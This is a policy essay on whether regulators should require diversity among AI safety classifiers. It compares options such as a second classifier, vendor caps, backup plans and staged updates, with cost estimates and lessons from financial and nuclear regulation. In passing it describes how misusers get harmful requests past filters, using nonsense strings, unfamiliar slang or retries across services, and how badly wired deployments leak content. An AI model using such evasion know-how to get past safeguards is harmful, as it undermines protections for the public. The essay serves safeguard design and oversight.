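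The US Air Force, by contrast, planned to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers. Experts reviewed the plan at a workshop in 2007. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), supported it because most attacks were thought to exploit mistakes in how computers were set up, and experts could check a single set-up carefully. To protect against flaws in the shared software, the report recommended arranging each computer's memory differently, so that an attack relying on the exact layout would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination "a very sensible defense".

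Set-up mistakes matter for safety classifiers too. A deployer's code may accidentally let content through when the classifier fails, or check the final answer but not the reasoning shown above it. A small company may therefore be safer with one well-tested classifier than with two that it has connected badly. Vendors could also do something similar to memory randomization by giving each deployer a slightly differently trained copy of their classifier. A nonsense string that exploits one copy's quirks might then fail on the others, but a request in unfamiliar slang would probably get past them all.

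### Five possible rules

"Requiring diversity" could mean several things, and some of the alternatives don't involve diversity at all.

| Rule | Failures it reduces | Main cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different classifiers in each product | Misses; outages at one vendor | Fees and more false alarms | Deployers and their users |
| A cap on any vendor's share | Outages and bad updates that hit most of the market | Some deployers can't use their preferred classifier | Those deployers and the largest vendor |
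| A tested backup and exit plan | Outages and closures | Running and testing the backup | Deployers |
| Direct supervision of critical vendors | Outages; biased thresholds, if the supervisor tests for misses | Inspections and compliance work | Vendors, and customers if prices rise |
| Staged updates, version notices and incident reports | Silent changes and bad updates | Slower fixes and keeping old versions available | Vendors, and users who wait for a fix |

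A cap is the hardest of these to put into practice. If a vendor reaches 50%, someone has to decide which customers must leave, and a deployer choosing a classifier can't know how close the vendor is to the limit. The result also depends on what the regulator counts. Qwen is the base for four of Wu and colleagues' nine product lines, so if the lines had equal shares, Qwen would have 44% and even a cap on base models wouldn't affect it. A cap doesn't lower the average product's miss rate, and it helps a misuser who can try several services and needs only one miss.

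Backup plans, by contrast, can greatly reduce the harm from an outage, but they don't change the market's structure or catch the harmful content that several vendors' classifiers all miss. Deployers also have to test their plans. In October 2025, Amazon's support site moved to another region as designed but still blocked legitimate customers. A deployer could switch off its main classifier for ten minutes during a quiet hour and see what happens. This test costs little if the backup is a small model on the deployer's own machines.

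Staged updates would have limited both the CrowdStrike failure and Cloudflare's November outage, and both companies have since adopted them. For each release, Cloudflare's teams define in advance which measurements would indicate a problem. A crash raises the error rate, but a safety classifier update that misses more harmful messages may only reduce the number of blocked messages, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The vendor would therefore also have to test the new version at every stage with messages whose correct classification is known.

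Only supervision deals directly with a biased threshold. Buying from two vendors doesn't remove the bias if both have the same reason to be lenient. A supervisor could send unannounced test messages through each service, but would have to include harmless ones, or vendors would learn to block too much.

### A budget for one deployer

Suppose the deployer in the earlier example handles a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Suppose also that a rule requires it to add a second classifier with the same error rates as the first and to block any message that either one flags.

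If the error correlation is again 0.3, misses fall from 50 a day to about 17, and false alarms rise by about 13,700. The prices below are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier's fee | $0.20 per 1,000 messages | $200 |
| Staff time for testing and upkeep | $50,000 a year | $137 |
| Extra false alarms | 13,700 at $0.10 each | $1,370 |
| Total | | $1,707 |

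The deployer pays about $51 for each harmful message it stops. Even a free second classifier would only lower that to about $45, because most of the cost comes from blocking harmless requests, which annoys users or drives them away. Users bear some of that cost.

The delay from a second classifier can be small if both run at the same time. Suppose each usually answers in 100 milliseconds but takes 500 for 5% of messages, independently of the other. Running the second after the first would add 120 milliseconds on average. Running both at once would add only 19, although the share of messages that take 500 milliseconds would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

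A second classifier also helps during outages. If each service is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the other, and the product would otherwise let messages through unchecked during an outage, the second classifier stops about four more harmful messages a day on average. That lowers the cost per harmful message stopped to about $45.

Whether requiring a second classifier is worthwhile depends on how much damage is done when harmful content gets missed, and who bears it. If a typical miss does $5 of damage, as it might in a product where the worst content is mild insults, the rule does more harm than good. If a miss does $500 of damage but only $20 of that falls on the deployer, the deployer won't buy a second classifier voluntarily, even though society as a whole would gain. A legal requirement makes sense only in the second case, so a rule that covered every product equally would be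 hard to defend.

The deployer could also use the second classifier only where misses do the most damage. Suppose 20,000 of the daily messages concern biology, chemistry or hacking, and 100 of those are harmful. Checking only these twice would cost about $168 a day and stop about three harmful messages. The cost per harmful message stopped is again about $51, because the staff cost per message stays the same, but the total is a tenth of the original and the money goes toward preventing the worst misses.

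For a small deployer with 10,000 messages a day and the same share of harmful ones, the fee falls to $2 and false alarms cost about $14, but staff time still costs $137. Each harmful message stopped then costs about $460, nine times as much as for the large deployer.

### What financial and nuclear regulators require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to manage their dependence on technology suppliers, but it does not require them to use two vendors for the same job. Article 28 requires tested exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. Article 29 requires firms to consider whether a contract would tie them to a supplier that is hard to replace, and to weigh alternatives such as using different suppliers. Article 6 makes a multi-vendor strategy optional.

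Any outside company that provides software or data services to a bank can count as a technology supplier under the act, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* So a bank that buys a safety classifier for its chatbot would probably have to treat the vendor as one. The bank would need an exit plan only if the chatbot supports an important enough function.

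DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities choose these suppliers. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities use these to assess how many firms depend on a supplier, what they use it for and how easily they could replace it. A supplier can object before the decision is final. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

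The registers may be the most useful part of this system to copy for safety classifiers. They would begin to show how many deployers depend on each vendor, but with gaps, because a contract doesn't show how many messages a classifier checks, and a downloaded model may involve no contract.

The authority in charge of a listed supplier can request information, inspect the supplier, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the authorities may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers, so they still have to plan for an outage at a listed one.

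The UK has a similar system, which also leaves firms free to keep sharing a provider. Its first four "critical third parties", Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on July 13, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators' rules require these suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruption and to report major incidents. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, who warned that when many firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

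UK regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A fixed fee that would be negligible for Amazon could push a small classifier vendor out of the market, so a badly designed supervision rule could increase concentration.

Nuclear regulators require diversity, but only where analysis shows a need for it. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has told reactor designers to assume that one software fault could disable every identical copy of a digital safety system at once. If the plant would then lose a safety function, the designer has to provide a different means of protection and explain why the same fault is unlikely to disable it too. This alternative can be a simpler, lower-grade system. Since 2023, the commission has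 also let designers use risk estimates to decide how much diversity they need.

The commission's 1994 guidance, NUREG/CR-6303, lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. For equipment, it ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. A rule for safety classifiers that only counted vendors would reverse that ranking. For classifiers, signal diversity might mean checking both the text and the account's past behavior, since wording that gets past the first check may not get past the second.

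### AI rules and AI suppliers

No AI law or code in force in December 2026 appears to require a deployer to use two different safety classifiers or to limit its dependence on one vendor. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It names redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to make high-risk systems robust. But redundancy is optional, and a second copy of the same classifier would seem to qualify.

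The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily, lists filters on prompts and answers among possible safeguards and calls for safeguards that withstand attack. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules apply mainly to companies that make powerful models and barely cover a smaller company that rents a model and buys a filter for it.

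After hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, senior European Commission officials said in July 2026 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A monitoring requirement could create a new monoculture if every developer bought the same tool.

Financial authorities have taken more interest in concentration. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria for critical suppliers in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies have shown interest in joining the system but there is no timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the current list of critical suppliers. Banks also have to consider AI developers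 they depend on indirectly, through another software supplier. They can easily overlook this kind of dependence when a safety classifier is built into a chatbot product.

The authorities' figures suggest that ordinary failures at suppliers deserve as much attention as attacks. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, and that few major incidents were malicious. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that third parties caused about a third of technology failures in the first annual DORA report. Neither figure is specific to AI, but most of the classifier outages described earlier also involved no attacker.

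### How a rule could go wrong

A deployer forced to buy a second classifier it doesn't want will look for the cheapest one that meets the rule. It might choose one that flags almost nothing, which costs little and rarely annoys users but stops little harm. In the antivirus tests, most pairs of engines did no better than the best single engine, even though those buyers had no reason to choose a bad one. The rule would therefore need a standard for what the second classifier catches.

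Two brands of classifier may also share a base model, training data or a host. A deployer could comply with the rule by pairing Llama Guard 3 with a small model trained to imitate it, or by running two classifiers in the same data center. Regulators could make vendors disclose all three, which would expose the obvious cases. But disclosure wouldn't show how much the classifiers' mistakes overlap, since some classifiers with no known link still miss the same messages.

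Small deployers would pay the most per message, so a regulator would be tempted to exempt them. Misusers could then move to the exempt services. In the earlier example, a misuser who tried four services with independent classifiers had an 18.5% chance of getting a harmful request through at least one of them. If each service adds a second classifier, as in the budget above, the chance falls to 6.5%. If one of the four is exempt and keeps a single classifier, the chance is 9.7%.

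An exemption in that example gives up about a quarter of the benefit, which may be acceptable if it keeps small companies in business. Basing exemptions on how dangerous a product's help could be would be wiser than basing them on company size. A two-person startup that offers an assistant for virologists needs a second classifier, while a pizza chain's chatbot can probably do without one. A diversity rule wouldn't affect people who run a capable language model with no filter on their own computers, so it becomes less useful as those models improve.

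If all four services in the example used the same pair of classifiers, the misuser's chance would be 1.7%. When harm takes just one miss, sharing one good pair is safer than giving each service its own. But if products fail closed, separate pairs are safer against outages, because one vendor's failure could stop all four services if they shared a pair. A single rule about diversity therefore can't be right for both risks.

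Large vendors can object that a cap would make everyone's classifier worse, because the attacks that classifiers learn from would be spread across several companies and each would see only some of them. Vendors could share examples of attacks, as antivirus companies do. But the largest vendor would lose some of its advantage by sharing, so it may not cooperate unless it has to.

Common standards would make it easier to change vendors, as Geer and colleagues wanted for Windows. If every vendor used the same list of harm categories, a deployer could switch without rewriting its policy. But the Air Force workshop warned that standards are themselves a monoculture. If a shared list left out a kind of harm, every classifier could miss it. A standard for the format of the verdict, with each vendor free to add categories, would avoid most of this problem.

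### Counting suppliers or measuring shared misses

A rule based on the number of suppliers is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check two invoices. A rule based on measured misses would require running the classifiers on the same harmful messages to see which ones get past both. The two rules can lead to opposite results. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian come from unrelated companies, so together they would satisfy the first rule. But on Waibl and colleagues' prompts, Granite Guardian appears to have caught at most 15 of the 56 that Qwen3Guard missed.

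Gorbett and colleagues define a measure that a regulator could use, the share of the better model's errors on which the other model disagrees. This share is about two-thirds in the budget above and at most 27% for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. A rule might require at least half, and the second classifier could then come from the same vendor as the first if the pair met that threshold.

A rule based only on this measure would penalize good classifiers. If two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful messages and share a third of their misses, about 1.7% of harmful messages get through. If two better classifiers each miss 1% and share 80% of their misses, only 0.8% get through, but the pair would fail the rule. A better rule would limit the share of harmful messages that get past the whole product. A deployer could meet that limit with two classifiers or one very good one, and would have no reason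 to buy a useless second classifier.

The limit would need to be paired with a limit on false alarms, or deployers could comply by blocking almost everything. Both limits should depend on the product. The test messages would have to stay secret and change often, and each major update to a classifier would require a new test.

A regulator or an industry body could test each classifier once for everyone, which would avoid the expense of every deployer running its own tests. Twenty classifiers form 190 possible pairs but need only 20 runs, because the overlap for any pair can be calculated from the stored verdicts. With 20,000 messages and the fee assumed above, the runs would cost about $80. Having three people label each message at $0.50 per label would cost $30,000. Small deployers could then pick a good pair from a published table, though they would still have to connect it properly and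 check that it works on their own traffic.

There is no obvious way to avoid the labelling. Gorbett and colleagues can prove some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". Two models that both accept both claims must share at least one error. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It revealed between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and how the researchers read them. Most harmful requests have no natural opposite, so people would still have to label them.

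A limit on misses wouldn't protect against outages or bad updates, because one excellent classifier can meet the limit and still go down. Those failures call for the tested backups and staged releases described above. Counting is more useful for those failures, as long as the regulator counts hosts and shared components instead of brands.
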